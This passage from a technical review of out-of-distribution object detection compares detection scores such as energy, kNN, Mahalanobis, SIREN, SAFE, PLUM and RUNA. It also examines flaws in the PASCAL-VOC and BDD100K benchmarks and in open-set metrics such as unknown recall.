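| New score (energy to kNN) | 3.5 / 1.6 | 4.2 / 5.0 |
| Reshaped features (kNN to SIREN-kNN) | 2.5 / 4.3 | 5.2 / 3.3 |

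In these results, changing the score helped about as much as reshaping the features, and it doesn't require retraining.

Reshaping the features did not by itself improve FPR95. SIREN-vMF's FPR95 was 8 to 10 points worse than plain energy's, even though its AUROC was 1.7 points higher on COCO and only 0.2 points lower on OpenImages. A minority of known objects with very low scores can raise FPR95 without lowering AUROC much. These objects may come from classes whose features don't fit the vMF shape.

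SIREN-kNN's lead over VOS is convincing only on OpenImages. On COCO, it led by 1.0 points in AUROC and 0.1 points in FPR95. Both leads are smaller than the spread in VOS's published COCO results, which is ±1.2 points for AUROC and ±2.9 for FPR95 (*SAFE*, Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022). SIREN took 2.1 hours to train, compared with 4.3 for VOS.

### What later runs found

Lee and colleagues reran many of the same scores using the public Faster R-CNN detectors. They applied the post-hoc scores to identical detections, but VOS and SIREN have their own retrained detectors, which produce different boxes. The table again gives COCO first and OpenImages second.

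| Score | VOC AUROC | VOC FPR95 | BDD100K AUROC | BDD100K FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.20 / 81.44 | 72.04 / 74.57 | 75.85 / 77.10 | 80.77 / 79.04 |
| Energy | 83.55 / 82.64 | 57.40 / 59.70 | 77.47 / 79.23 | 60.03 / 55.95 |
| Mahalanobis | 57.98 / 55.40 | 96.88 / 97.56 | 88.09 / 87.06 | 56.97 / 59.45 |
| kNN | 84.74 / 81.98 | 60.28 / 60.76 | 90.11 / 90.83 | 42.53 / 39.41 |
| ViM | 74.61 / 72.24 | 92.02 / 92.54 | 90.44 / 90.66 | 45.80 / 46.95 |
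| VOS | 89.61 / 85.70 | 46.35 / 54.44 | 86.50 / 88.73 | 45.88 / 37.00 |
| SIREN | 88.41 / 87.15 | 51.69 / 53.13 | – | – |

On PASCAL-VOC, kNN's advantage over energy mostly disappeared. Its AUROC was 1.2 points higher than energy's on COCO but 0.7 points lower on OpenImages, and its FPR95 was worse on both. Wilson and colleagues reported a third set of kNN results, with AUROCs of 86.1% and 85.1%. They used the 100th neighbour because it gave the strongest results they saw. Across the three papers, AUROC on COCO ranges from 84.7% to 87.1% for kNN and from 83.5% to 83.7% for energy. kNN depends on k and on which vectors engineers store, while energy has no settings to choose.

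The benefit of reshaping the features held up better. SIREN's AUROC was 3.7 and 5.2 points above plain kNN's. Lee and colleagues list one SIREN score, and its results are close to those of SIREN-kNN. VOS did better than SIREN on COCO this time and worse on OpenImages, so neither is clearly better overall.

On BDD100K, by contrast, kNN's AUROC was about 12 points higher than energy's, and kNN on an ordinary detector also had a higher AUROC than VOS. Even Mahalanobis distance beat energy's AUROC by 10.6 and 7.8 points, although its FPR95 was better only on COCO. ViM, which adds a feature term to energy, did much worse than energy on PASCAL-VOC but much better on BDD100K.

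Box size doesn't explain why Mahalanobis distance does so much better on driving scenes. When Lee and colleagues compared boxes only with others of similar size, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis score on the usual feature vector fell slightly on BDD100K, from 87.8% to 86.6%.

A likelier reason is that a street scene differs from a typical COCO photograph in much more than its objects. To measure this effect, Lee and colleagues paired each detection with a box of the same size, placed at random in the same image where the detector had found nothing. A score that responds only to objects should have an AUROC of 50% on these background boxes. On BDD100K, Mahalanobis distance differed from 50% by 14 points with COCO and 27 with OpenImages, so some of its apparent success probably comes from the surroundings. Energy differed by 14 and 15 points and kNN by only 8 and 4, so the surroundings probably don't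 explain kNN's lead over energy.

### SAFE trains a classifier on features

SAFE, short for "sensitivity-aware features", trains a small network to recognise unusual feature vectors from a detector. It does not measure a distance, and it leaves the detector unchanged.

Wilson and colleagues chose the layers by combining two findings from image classification. Residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward and add it to a later output, help preserve differences between inputs. Batch normalisation rescales features using averages and variances from the training data, which can produce abnormally large values on unfamiliar images. ResNet-50, the network that supplies the detector's image features, has four layers that combine a residual convolution with batch normalisation. SAFE works as follows:

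1. Make a disturbed copy of each training image by nudging every pixel in the direction that increases the detector's loss, x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ). Here J is the loss and ε sets the size of the nudge.
2. Run the detector on the clean image to get its boxes.
3. Extract the features inside each box from the four layers, for both versions of the image, and join them into one vector per object.
4. Train a three-layer network to distinguish clean objects from disturbed ones.
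5. At test time, use this network's output as the OOD score.

This approach needs the training images but no outside data. A disturbed picture of a horse still shows a horse, so the classifier can detect a new kind of object only if that object affects the four layers in much the same way as a disturbed picture does.

The results varied widely between OOD sets. With PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages, SAFE had an AUROC of 92.3% and an FPR95 of 20.1%, compared with 85.2% and 51.3% for VOS. With COCO, its FPR95 matched that of VOS at about 47%, but its AUROC was only 80.3%, below that of MSP. The COCO figures imply that, under SAFE, a typical known object outscores the OOD objects that get past the threshold only about 58% to 64% of the time, compared with 76% to 82% under VOS. SAFE therefore identifies about half of the COCO objects easily but is not much better than guessing on the rest.

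Changing the backbone, the network that supplies the image features, also had a large effect. With RegNetX instead of ResNet-50, SAFE's AUROC on COCO rose from 80.3% to 87.0%. VOS gained up to 3.6 points from the same change, as much as the gains reported for many new methods. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same backbone.

Wilson and colleagues tested their choice of four layers for SAFE by training the classifier on other layers. Four randomly chosen layers gave AUROCs of 65.2% on COCO and 68.8% on OpenImages, far below SAFE's. But all 60 convolutional layers gave 81.3% and 89.9%, and a set of 12 residual layers gave 81.9% and 91.3%. SAFE's four layers were better than these larger sets on OpenImages and slightly worse on COCO, so their main advantage may be that they need a smaller classifier.

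Lee and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tested whether SAFE responds to objects or to the source of the image. They kept the COCO images of unknown objects but replaced the known objects from PASCAL-VOC with objects of the same classes from COCO. A score that responds to the object should have about the same AUROC after the swap. SAFE's fell by 28.4 points, from 78.6% to about 50%, which is chance. No other score they tested changed by more than 3.4 points. SAFE was also off by up to 44 points on the background boxes. Much of its success on the benchmark therefore seems to come from distinguishing between the two datasets' images.

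### Mahalanobis distance on earlier features

PLUM, a score from Lee and colleagues, ranks boxes within size and edge groups. It uses Mahalanobis distance, which performed worst in the 2022 table, on features from the last backbone stage. It needs no retraining, outside data or additional model.

On PASCAL-VOC, PLUM had AUROCs of 91.5% against COCO and 94.5% against OpenImages, compared with 84.7% and 82.0% for kNN on the same detections. On BDD100K, PLUM reached 95.1% and 97.5%. These were the highest AUROCs in Lee and colleagues' comparison, which also included the retrained detectors.

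The improvement on PASCAL-VOC depends on using the earlier layer and the groups together, which raised average AUROC by more than the sum of their separate gains. On BDD100K, the last backbone stage reached 94.4% AUROC without the groups. Adding the groups raised AUROC only to 96.3% but cut FPR95 from 38.8% to 19.1%.

This is strong evidence that Mahalanobis distance fails on PASCAL-VOC because of how engineers usually apply it, not because measuring distance is a bad idea. It is weaker evidence about whether Mahalanobis distance is better than kNN, since kNN might benefit from the same layer and groups.

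PLUM is also less sensitive to badly placed boxes. Lee and colleagues randomly moved the edges of each box, so that the new boxes had an average IoU of 0.64 with the originals. PLUM's AUROC fell by at most 0.6 points, while ordinary Mahalanobis distance and ViM lost 8 to 16 points.

Small objects are still harder for PLUM. On PASCAL-VOC with COCO, counting only boxes away from the image edge, its AUROC was 84.8% for boxes smaller than about 112 pixels across and 94.2% for boxes between about 224 and 448 pixels. Its result on OpenImages may also be too high, because it had an AUROC of 73.5% on background boxes from PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages, where a score that responds only to objects would get 50%. However, it passed the image-source test with a change of only 0.6 points.

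### Adding a larger model

Other recent methods check a detection with a second model trained on a far larger collection of images. An elephant is unknown to a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, but a model trained on huge numbers of captioned web images has almost certainly been trained on pictures of both elephants and cows, so it can distinguish between them. Results on COCO and OpenImages, which mostly show common things, may therefore be weak evidence of how well these methods handle objects that are unfamiliar to both models.

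Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RUNA*, use CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors and places matching pairs close together. One CLIP image encoder processes the cropped object and another processes the whole photograph. RUNA averages their outputs and passes the result through a final layer to get a vector v. It also turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector t_i for each known class. The score is the largest cosine similarity:

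RUNA score = max_i cos(v, t_i)

RUNA uses a distance-based score in CLIP's feature space. The score has the same form as the vMF score with equal concentrations, except that the class prototypes come from text. RUNA leaves the Faster R-CNN detector unchanged but adjusts CLIP's final layer using ten labelled objects per class, for a total of 200 on PASCAL-VOC and 100 on BDD100K.

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately. The table gives AUROC, with COCO first and OpenImages second.

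| CLIP input | Adjusted on known objects? | PASCAL-VOC | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | no | 84.65 / 91.19 | 69.10 / 70.94 |
| Whole image | no | 87.49 / 91.45 | 84.19 / 89.21 |
| Both | no | 88.92 / 91.78 | 85.37 / 89.90 |
| Crop | yes | 90.17 / 92.01 | 92.26 / 93.34 |
| Both | yes | 92.48 / 93.63 | 93.92 / 96.76 |

On BDD100K, unadjusted CLIP did worse than MSP when given only the crop. Zhang and colleagues note that the dataset's small, partly hidden and badly lit objects are hard for models trained on more general images. Adjusting CLIP with ten examples per class raised AUROC by more than 22 points. The encoder that uses the whole image reached 84% and 89% without adjustment, which may be partly because CLIP can distinguish types of scene, such as roads and kitchens.

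RUNA, PLUM and SAFE have all published results for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. The table uses each method's own figures.

| Method | What it adds | VOC AUROC | VOC FPR95 | BDD100K AUROC | BDD100K FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | small classifier, disturbed training images | 80.30 / 92.28 | 47.40 / 20.06 | 88.96 / 94.64 | 32.56 / 16.04 |
| PLUM | class statistics, reference boxes | 91.46 / 94.50 | 44.16 / 29.25 | 95.07 / 97.51 | 24.35 / 13.87 |
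| RUNA | CLIP, ten labelled objects per class | 92.48 / 93.63 | 30.67 / 26.07 | 93.92 / 96.76 | 16.85 / 9.95 |

PLUM has a higher AUROC than RUNA in three of the four pairings, but RUNA has a lower FPR95 in all four. The largest FPR95 gap is on PASCAL-VOC with COCO, where RUNA accepts 31% of OOD detections and PLUM accepts 44%. The detectors are similar, but RUNA benefits from CLIP's training data, so the two aren't compared on equal terms.

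Some of the older results that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison should also be treated with caution. They list SIREN's AUROC on PASCAL-VOC as 86.9% with COCO as the OOD set, while Du and colleagues reported 89.7% for its kNN score. In the BDD100K half of their table, another CLIP method and VOS have identical AUROCs on both OOD sets, which looks like a copying error.

CLIP also adds computing time. With the encoder Zhang and colleagues chose, scoring took 84 milliseconds for one image and 410 milliseconds for ten, using the crop encoder alone.

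Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present a method called RONIN in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting*. RONIN erases the detected object and uses an image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, to fill the gap with an object of the predicted class. If the detector labelled an elephant "cow", the generator produces a cow, which looks little like the original. If the object really was a cow, the two should look more alike. RONIN then uses CLIP to compare the original with the new object, and each of them with the class name, and combines the three similarities into one score.

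The published comparison for RONIN uses Deformable DETR and only part of the benchmark, so its results don't belong in the same table as those above. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) follows the same set-up, with the first 400 images from PASCAL-VOC, COCO and OpenImages and the first 200 from BDD100K. It ranks methods that need no training on the known dataset by AUROC and FPR95 on both OOD sets, then averages the ranks. RONIN's average rank was 2.0 on PASCAL-VOC and 2.6 on BDD100K. The paper's own method, also called SAM3-O2D2, ranked first on every measure, so RONIN was second on every PASCAL-VOC measure.

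RONIN takes a lot of computation because it has to generate an image region for every object, and it may misjudge small objects. *Dream-Box* notes that Stable Diffusion 2 can erase an object instead of drawing one when the masked area is too small, so it generates objects only in boxes larger than 2,000 pixels, or about 45 by 45. A distant car could then look inconsistent with its label even though the label is right.

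SAM3-O2D2 checks the label without generating anything. It gives the predicted class name to SAM3, a model that finds objects from a text description, and looks for a SAM3 box in the same place. If SAM3 finds no cow where the detector reported one, the method flags the detection as OOD. SAM3's detector runs once for each distinct class in the image, so seven objects from three classes need three runs. The best results came from requiring only a small overlap between the two boxes, with an IoU threshold of 0.1. Görnhardt and colleagues warn that this threshold may not work as well elsewhere, because the benchmark assumes that known and unknown objects never appear in the same image.

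## What does the standard benchmark get wrong, and what does it not measure?

The standard benchmark counts every detection in an OOD photograph as OOD, which is fair only if the photograph contains no objects from the classes the detector was trained on. Two research groups found such objects. Montoya and colleagues went through the photographs by eye, while He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, searched one of the OOD sets with another detector.

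AUROC and FPR95 cover only the objects that the detector draws a box around, which leaves out most unknown objects. This is a larger problem than the faulty photographs, and removing them would not fix it.

### Known objects in the OOD photographs

Montoya and colleagues found people or parts of people in 106 images, dining tables in 142 and other known classes in four. "Dining table" is one of the 20 PASCAL-VOC classes. In several of the images with dining tables, annotators had labelled the food, spoons and glasses but not the table, so a search of the labels would not have found it.

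Suppose the detector draws a box around one of these tables and correctly labels it "dining table", and the OOD score classifies it as known. The label and the OOD classification are both correct, but the benchmark counts the detection as a false positive.

He and colleagues examined the benchmark's 1,852 OpenImages photographs with a detector trained on more than 500 categories and found 220 known objects in 104 of them. Those photographs are under 6% of the set, but the known objects made up 12.75% of all detections by the model trained on PASCAL-VOC and 13.77% by the one trained on BDD100K, because detectors learn to box known objects.

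The effect on FPR95 is easy to estimate. If a share c of the supposed OOD detections are really known objects, and the score accepts 95% of these as it does other known objects, then

measured FPR95 = (1 − c)·f + c·95%

where f is the FPR95 on the real unknown objects. With c at 13%, a score with a true FPR95 of 40% would appear to have one of 47%, and a perfect score would appear to have one of 12%. A useless score would stay at 95%. The error therefore penalizes good scores most and makes the differences between scores look smaller.

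When He and colleagues removed the faulty images, FPR95 fell by 9.85 percentage points for PASCAL-VOC and 5.58 for BDD100K. For PASCAL-VOC, the formula predicts a drop of at most about 6 points for any of the seven scores they compared. The actual drop may be larger because deleting a photograph also removes any unknown objects in it. Both figures are rough estimates because they depend on a model's classification of objects as known.

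A related mistake, which can do more damage, is to treat a class the classifier has trained on as unknown. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested an OOD score on a document classifier and got an AUROC of 33%, far below chance. The classifier had trained on memos, the supposedly unknown class, and memos were also in the reference data that defined what was familiar. After retraining without memos, the same score had an AUROC of 91%.

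### Unknown objects in the known photographs

The benchmark also makes the opposite error. PASCAL-VOC's test photographs include camels and penguins, which aren't among its classes. If the detector labels a camel "horse" and the OOD score flags it, the benchmark counts the camel as a known object that was wrongly rejected.

He et al. estimate that 8.7% of the PASCAL-VOC test images and 16.5% of the BDD100K test images contain at least one unknown object. For PASCAL-VOC, they counted 746 unknown objects and 12,648 known ones. If the detector boxed all of these objects, 5.6% of its "known" detections would really be unknown. Even a perfect score would have to accept some of these unknown objects to accept the required 95% of detections. In practice the detector boxes only some of the unknown objects, but each one can lower the threshold, so that more objects in the OOD photographs are accepted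 as known.

He and colleagues also blame high FPR95s on odd-looking known objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. Removing these outliers from the PASCAL-VOC test lowered FPR95 from 54% to 45% for kNN and from 72% to 68% for MSP, and left energy at 93%. But a detector in use will encounter some unusual birds and should still treat them as known objects, so removing them makes the test easier without making it more accurate. The comparison also favours kNN, because He and colleagues used distances to identify the outliers and so probably removed many of the known objects that a distance score would wrongly flag.

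### Photographs without boxes

A photograph in which the detector finds nothing has no effect on AUROC or FPR95. Montoya and colleagues counted these cases, and the table gives the percentage of OOD photographs with no detections.

| Detector | Trained on PASCAL-VOC (COCO / OpenImages) | Trained on BDD100K (COCO / OpenImages) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 35.8 / 27.4 | 45.3 / 59.2 |
| Faster R-CNN with VOS | 32.6 / 24.1 | 40.4 / 53.7 |

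An AUROC for the BDD100K detector on OpenImages describes only about 41% of the photographs, because the detector returned no detections in the rest. The detector trained with VOS left fewer photographs without detections, so any difference in AUROC between the two partly reflects which objects were scored.

AUROC and FPR95 can be perfect even when a detector misses most of the unknown objects. In an invented example, ten photographs each contain one unknown object. The detector draws four boxes in them, three around unknown objects and one around a shadow. It also detects 20 known objects in other photographs, and its OOD scores rate all 20 as more likely to be known than any of the four boxes. All 80 pairings of a known object with one of the four boxes are in the right order, so AUROC is 100% and FPR95 is 0%. But seven of the ten unknown objects have no box. If the detector had boxed only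 the shadow, AUROC would still be 100%.

Montoya and colleagues tested a distance-based score on features from the region proposal network of a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K. With COCO as the OOD data, the score's AUROC was 96.6%, but it correctly flagged only 4.2% of the labelled unknown objects.

### Counting the objects that were missed

FindMeIfYouCan, Montoya and colleagues' replacement benchmark, compares the detector's boxes with labelled unknown objects. A box matches an object if their IoU is at least 0.5. Each unknown object then has one of three outcomes. It is flagged if a matching box has the label "unknown", misnamed if the matching box keeps a known label, and ignored if no box matches it. The main metrics are:

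- unknown recall = flagged objects / all labelled unknown objects
- normalised open-set error = misnamed objects / all labelled unknown objects
- unknown precision = flagged objects / all boxes flagged as unknown

In the invented example, unknown recall is 30%, the normalised open-set error is zero, and unknown precision is 75% because one of the four flagged boxes contains only a shadow. If one of the three unknown objects had scored higher than half of the known detections, the system would have accepted it as known. Unknown recall would then have been 20%, open-set error 10%, unknown precision 67% and AUROC 87.5%.

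The open-set error counts used by Miller and colleagues depend on how many unknown objects a dataset contains. Dividing the counts by that number makes results comparable between datasets.

To build the new test sets, Montoya and colleagues removed photographs with labelled known objects, then checked the rest by hand for unlabelled ones. For PASCAL-VOC, they also added new photographs and divided the collection by how closely the unknown objects resemble known classes. "Near" objects include zebras (similar to horses), foxes (dogs), laptops (televisions) and beds (couches), while objects without such a counterpart are "far". Carrots and forks are also "near" because of their connection with dining tables, so the division isn't based purely on appearance. The BDD100K sets are called "farther" because CLIP's image vectors differ more between BDD100K and its OOD photographs.

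| Split | Detector's training data | COCO images | OpenImages images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | PASCAL-VOC | 1,174 | 908 |
| Far | PASCAL-VOC | 938 | 1,179 |
| Farther | BDD100K | 1,873 | 1,695 |

The detectors correctly flagged about 14% of near unknown objects, averaged over several detectors and scores. In the farther split, they flagged about 3% with output-based scores and 9% with feature-based ones.

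The results for an ordinary Faster R-CNN help explain why these numbers are so low. Each cell gives unknown recall, then normalised open-set error, both in percent and measured on COCO images.

| Score | Near | Far | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 10.2 / 33.5 | 5.2 / 15.2 | 1.9 / 3.3 |
| Energy | 24.8 / 16.0 | 9.9 / 9.8 | 3.0 / 2.0 |
| kNN | 5.0 / 39.6 | 1.7 / 18.9 | 3.2 / 1.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.2 / 44.6 | 0.1 / 20.6 | 3.1 / 2.0 |

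Adding the two numbers in a cell gives the share of unknown objects that the detector boxed. This share is about 41–45% for near objects, 20% for far ones and 5% for farther ones, and it hardly depends on the OOD score. The score only determines whether a boxed object is flagged as unknown or misnamed as a known class. On the farther split, even a perfect score could not raise unknown recall much above 5%, because the detector did not box the other 95% of the objects.

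Near objects are therefore both easier to find and easier to misname. A zebra looks enough like a horse that a detector can draw a box around it and label it "horse". Montoya and colleagues contrast this with image classification, where researchers usually consider near classes the harder case. A classifier always labels the whole image, so it can't miss an object the way a detector can.

He and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own near and far sets, each containing 1,000 OpenImages photographs. Their PASCAL-VOC Faster R-CNN made 2,150 detections on the near set and 1,335 on the far set, and a YOLOv10 made 946 and 440. Part of the difference may be because some far-set photographs show plain backgrounds with no recognizable object to box.

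The two groups disagree about what counts as a good result. He et al. count every detection on their OOD photographs as an error, so the ideal count is zero. They fine-tune detectors to treat unfamiliar objects as background, which lowers the count but should also reduce unknown recall.

On the farther split, feature-based scores lead on average almost entirely because of one detector, RT-DETR, on which kNN flagged 24.8% of the COCO objects and MSP flagged 11.8%. On Faster R-CNN, kNN and energy were practically equal. RT-DETR had also trained on COCO before Montoya and colleagues fine-tuned it, so many of the "unknown" objects were not new to it.

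On Faster R-CNN, energy did much better than kNN for both near and far objects, although earlier tests on PASCAL-VOC had found little difference between the two scores. Here kNN flagged only about 11% of the near COCO objects that had a box. In Lee and colleagues' rerun on the original benchmark, it flagged about 40% of the COCO detections. The test images differ, but the gap is large enough that the choice of k and of the stored vectors may also have contributed.

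Unknown precision can mislead when read alone. Mahalanobis distance had 100% precision on the far COCO objects because the few boxes it flagged were all correct, but it found only 0.1% of the objects. Unknown precision still adds information that the older metrics, AUROC and FPR95, lack. Across all of Montoya and colleagues' results, those two metrics correlated with the other open-set metrics (0.56 to 0.70 in absolute value) but not with unknown precision.

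### A new object or a new scene?

A score can have a high AUROC on BDD100K by separating road scenes from everyday photographs, as Mahalanobis distance seems to do in part.

The known objects that He and colleagues found in the OOD photographs suggest that other scores do this too. A score that responded only to the object would treat a person in an OpenImages photograph like a pedestrian in BDD100K. If 13.77% of the OOD detections are known objects, such a score could not have an AUROC above about 93% or an FPR95 below about 13%, even if it separated all the unknown objects perfectly. But PLUM's published AUROC on these two datasets is 97.5%, and RUNA's FPR95 is 10%. These methods probably give low scores to many of the known objects as well, perhaps because a close-up of a face looks very different from a pedestrian seen from a car. The 13.77% is an estimate for He and colleagues' detector,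 so these limits are only approximate for a Faster R-CNN.

The detector's features can also depend on the surroundings. He and colleagues mapped which parts of a box produced the strongest features in a YOLOv10. They found many false "bird" detections in leafy scenes, where the strongest features came from the vegetation rather than from any object. A distance score computed from these features could also change with the vegetation.

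To separate the two explanations, researchers would need known and unknown objects in both kinds of scene.

| | Road scene | Everyday photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Known object | car on a road | car in a holiday photograph |
| Unknown object | horse on a road | horse in a field |

The BDD100K benchmark compares a car on a road with a horse in a field, so the object and the scene change together. A better test would compare a car and a horse on the same kind of road. A score that detects unknown objects should still have a high AUROC, while the AUROC of a score that detects changes of scene should fall to about 50%. A second test would compare cars on roads with cars in holiday photographs. An AUROC near 50% would be good here, because both objects are known.

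Lee and colleagues' image-source test, in which SAFE's performance fell to chance level, was of the first kind. But it used PASCAL-VOC and COCO, which both contain everyday photographs, so the result may not hold for driving scenes. A test on driving scenes could take its unknown objects from CODA, a 2022 dataset of unusual situations on real roads that *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) cites. The known objects should also come from CODA, because differences in camera or location between CODA and BDD100K would bring back the same problem.

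The confound also weakens a conclusion from FindMeIfYouCan. Faster R-CNN drew boxes around 20% of far objects and 5% of farther ones, but the farther results come from a different detector, trained on ten classes instead of 20 and on another kind of scene. Any of these differences could have lowered the number of boxes. The comparison between near and far objects is more reliable because the same detector processed both.

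### Detectors that learn to box unknown objects

Some open-set detectors add an "unknown" class to the known ones and are trained to draw boxes around unknown objects. The main difficulty is finding training examples, since annotators haven't labelled the unknown objects. Montoya and colleagues note that these methods usually train on unknowns that are labelled or "pseudo-labelled", meaning that the method assigns the label automatically.

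In *Towards Open World Object Detection*, the pseudo-labels come from the region proposal network. A region that the network scores highly as an object, but that doesn't overlap any labelled object, becomes an example of "unknown". OW-DETR, a detection transformer published by Gupta, Narayan and colleagues in 2022, adapts the idea to queries:

1. Match each labelled object to one query, as in ordinary training.
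2. For every query left over, average the strength of the image features inside its predicted box.
3. Give the few boxes with the strongest features the pseudo-label "unknown".
4. Train the class output on the known labels and these pseudo-labels together. Also train a separate output to distinguish objects of any kind from background.

Ordinary training treats all leftover queries as background, including any that found a real but unlabeled object. OW-DETR trains the detector to label some of them "unknown" instead. The method relies on objects producing stronger features than their surroundings, which is often but not always true. A patterned wall could be labeled "unknown", while a grey mattress on a grey road might not be. The examples of unknown objects also come from the training photographs, so the detector has to generalize to kinds of objects that don't appear in them.

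"Open-world" detection adds a stage in which people name some of the unknown objects and the detector learns them as new classes. *Towards Open World Detection* (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025) describes the broader aim as perceiving every object in a scene, whether or not its class was in the training data.

Unknown recall is the usual measure of success, but it is easy to inflate. A detector could find nearly everything by covering the image with thousands of boxes labelled "unknown". *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) therefore limits each detector to 100 predictions per image. Even then, a detector can improve its recall by using more of the 100 for unknown objects. *NEST* (2026) reports that part of its gain came from this. In a fairer test, with the number of unknown predictions held equal, it still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects as the detectors it was compared with.

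Larger gains have come on aerial images. *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) reports unknown recall 19 to 24 percentage points above the best competing method in each of three stages. The detector labeled only two unknown objects as known classes in the first two stages and none in the third. Aerial images differ greatly from street scenes, so a car's detector might not benefit as much.

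We can't tell from these figures how many more unknown objects an open-world detector would find than an ordinary detector with an energy or kNN score. FindMeIfYouCan uses different photographs, and its ordinary detectors discard boxes below a confidence threshold chosen for known objects. Montoya and colleagues suggest lowering that threshold so that the OOD score can be applied to more boxes, but this would also let through more false detections.

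### What missing labels do to these metrics

Open-set metrics are only as reliable as the labels, and even the standard datasets leave many objects unlabelled. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators search four datasets again for objects of the existing classes. The number of labelled objects rose by 40% in COCO's validation images, from 36,781 to 51,487, and by 8.6% in PASCAL-VOC. Most of the additions were small, partly hidden or in dense groups. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels high and with a clear class reduced the number of missing boxes in COCO from 16,219 to 2,685.

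Missing labels make unknown precision look too low. Suppose a detector flags 40 boxes as unknown. Twenty match labelled unknown objects, ten contain unknown objects that nobody labelled, and ten contain only background. The measured precision is 50%, but 75% of the boxes contain unknown objects. This may partly explain why precision was only about 23% for both energy and kNN on the farther COCO images.

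The effect on recall depends on which labels are missing. If the detector in the same example finds 20 of 100 labelled objects, the measured recall is 20%. If it also finds 10 of another 100 objects that are unlabelled, the true recall is 30 out of 200, or 15%. Unlabelled objects tend to be small or hidden, and detectors often miss such objects, so published recall is probably too high in many cases.

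Penquitt and colleagues looked only for objects of each dataset's own classes, and the gaps in annotation are wider for unknown objects. COCO has no class for lamps, so a detector that correctly flags a lamp as unknown would get a false positive even if the annotators had found every object they were asked to label. This is why Montoya and colleagues keep AUROC alongside the open-set metrics. AUROC needs no annotated boxes, so the lamp correctly counts as OOD, but so does a box around a shadow.

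Comparisons between detectors may be more reliable than the absolute numbers. Penquitt and colleagues found that better labels changed the detectors' results considerably but left their ranking largely the same. However, they measured performance on known classes. Rankings by unknown precision could be less stable, because a detector that finds more small or unlisted objects also has more real objects counted as false positives.

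## Do the results carry over between CNN detectors and detection transformers?

Every detector has features, so a distance score can be applied to any detector. Du and colleagues call SIREN "model-agnostic" for this reason and contrast it with scores that depend on the detector's output layer. For example, Faster R-CNN applies a softmax, while Deformable DETR uses a separate sigmoid for each class.

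But a score that can be computed may still fail to rank known objects above unknown ones. For detectors trained on PASCAL-VOC, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 50% (chance) with Deformable DETR and 87% to 97% with RT-DETR. Both are detection transformers, so results don't carry over reliably even within that family.

### Distances on Deformable DETR

The table gives Du and colleagues' results for Deformable DETR in percent, with COCO first and OpenImages second. Mahalanobis distance and plain kNN use the ordinary detector, while the other methods retrain it.

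| Score | VOC AUROC | VOC FPR95 | BDD100K AUROC | BDD100K FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 50.28 / 49.08 | 97.39 / 97.88 | 76.83 / 77.98 | 70.86 / 71.43 |
| kNN | 62.15 / 59.64 | 91.80 / 91.36 | 80.90 / 79.64 | 64.75 / 61.13 |
| VOS | 54.40 / 52.77 | 97.46 / 97.07 | 77.33 / 76.62 | 76.44 / 72.58 |
| OW-DETR | 55.70 / 57.80 | 93.09 / 93.82 | 70.29 / 73.78 | 80.78 / 77.37 |
| DisMax | 75.21 / 70.66 | 82.05 / 76.37 | 72.14 / 67.18 | 77.62 / 81.23 |
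| SIREN-vMF | 76.10 / 71.05 | 75.49 / 78.36 | 80.06 / 79.77 | 67.54 / 66.31 |
| SIREN-kNN | 78.23 / 74.93 | 64.77 / 65.99 | 86.56 / 89.00 | 53.97 / 47.28 |

On PASCAL-VOC with COCO, moving from Faster R-CNN to Deformable DETR cut kNN's AUROC from 87% to 62%. VOS fell from 89% to 54%, which Du and colleagues attribute to the transformer's irregular features, since VOS draws its outliers from Gaussians. Retraining with SIREN added 16 points to kNN on Deformable DETR, compared with 2.5 on Faster R-CNN. Much of SIREN's advantage on the transformer therefore comes from the ordinary features' poor performance.

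The table has no rows for MSP, ODIN or energy. Du and colleagues say these scores don't apply directly to a detector with sigmoid outputs, and Lee and colleagues left out MSP and energy for the same reason. Neither study therefore compares distance with plain confidence on a transformer. The comparison is still technically possible, because sigmoid logits can go into the same formulas.

DisMax comes closest to filling the gap. It learns class prototypes during training, but Du and colleagues describe its score as a combination of several output-based measures. It did 13 points better than plain kNN on PASCAL-VOC with COCO but 9 points worse on BDD100K with COCO. The two methods also differ in both score and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

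Lee and colleagues reran the two plain distances on the Deformable DETR detectors that Du and colleagues had published. On PASCAL-VOC, Mahalanobis distance scored 50.4% and 49.1% and kNN scored 59.5% and 57.1%, nearly as poor as before. On BDD100K, kNN rose to 87.6% and 91.6%, 7 and 12 points above the original figures, although the choice of k and stored vectors favoured the rerun. Both groups used the same trained weights, so the rerun tests the scoring but not whether another Deformable DETR would behave the same way.

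### The ranking reverses on RT-DETR

Montoya and colleagues tested post-hoc scores, including MSP and energy, on the transformer RT-DETR as well as on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8, using the near, far and farther photographs of FindMeIfYouCan. Each cell below gives AUROC, then FPR95, for detectors trained on PASCAL-VOC.

| Detector and score | COCO near | OpenImages near | COCO far | OpenImages far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
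| Faster R-CNN, MSP | 73.8 / 88.3 | 70.5 / 90.4 | 77.3 / 88.0 | 75.4 / 87.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, energy | 86.5 / 45.5 | 81.5 / 57.9 | 82.3 / 56.2 | 81.8 / 52.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, Mahalanobis | 59.8 / 95.9 | 59.7 / 94.6 | 64.9 / 95.5 | 60.3 / 95.9 |
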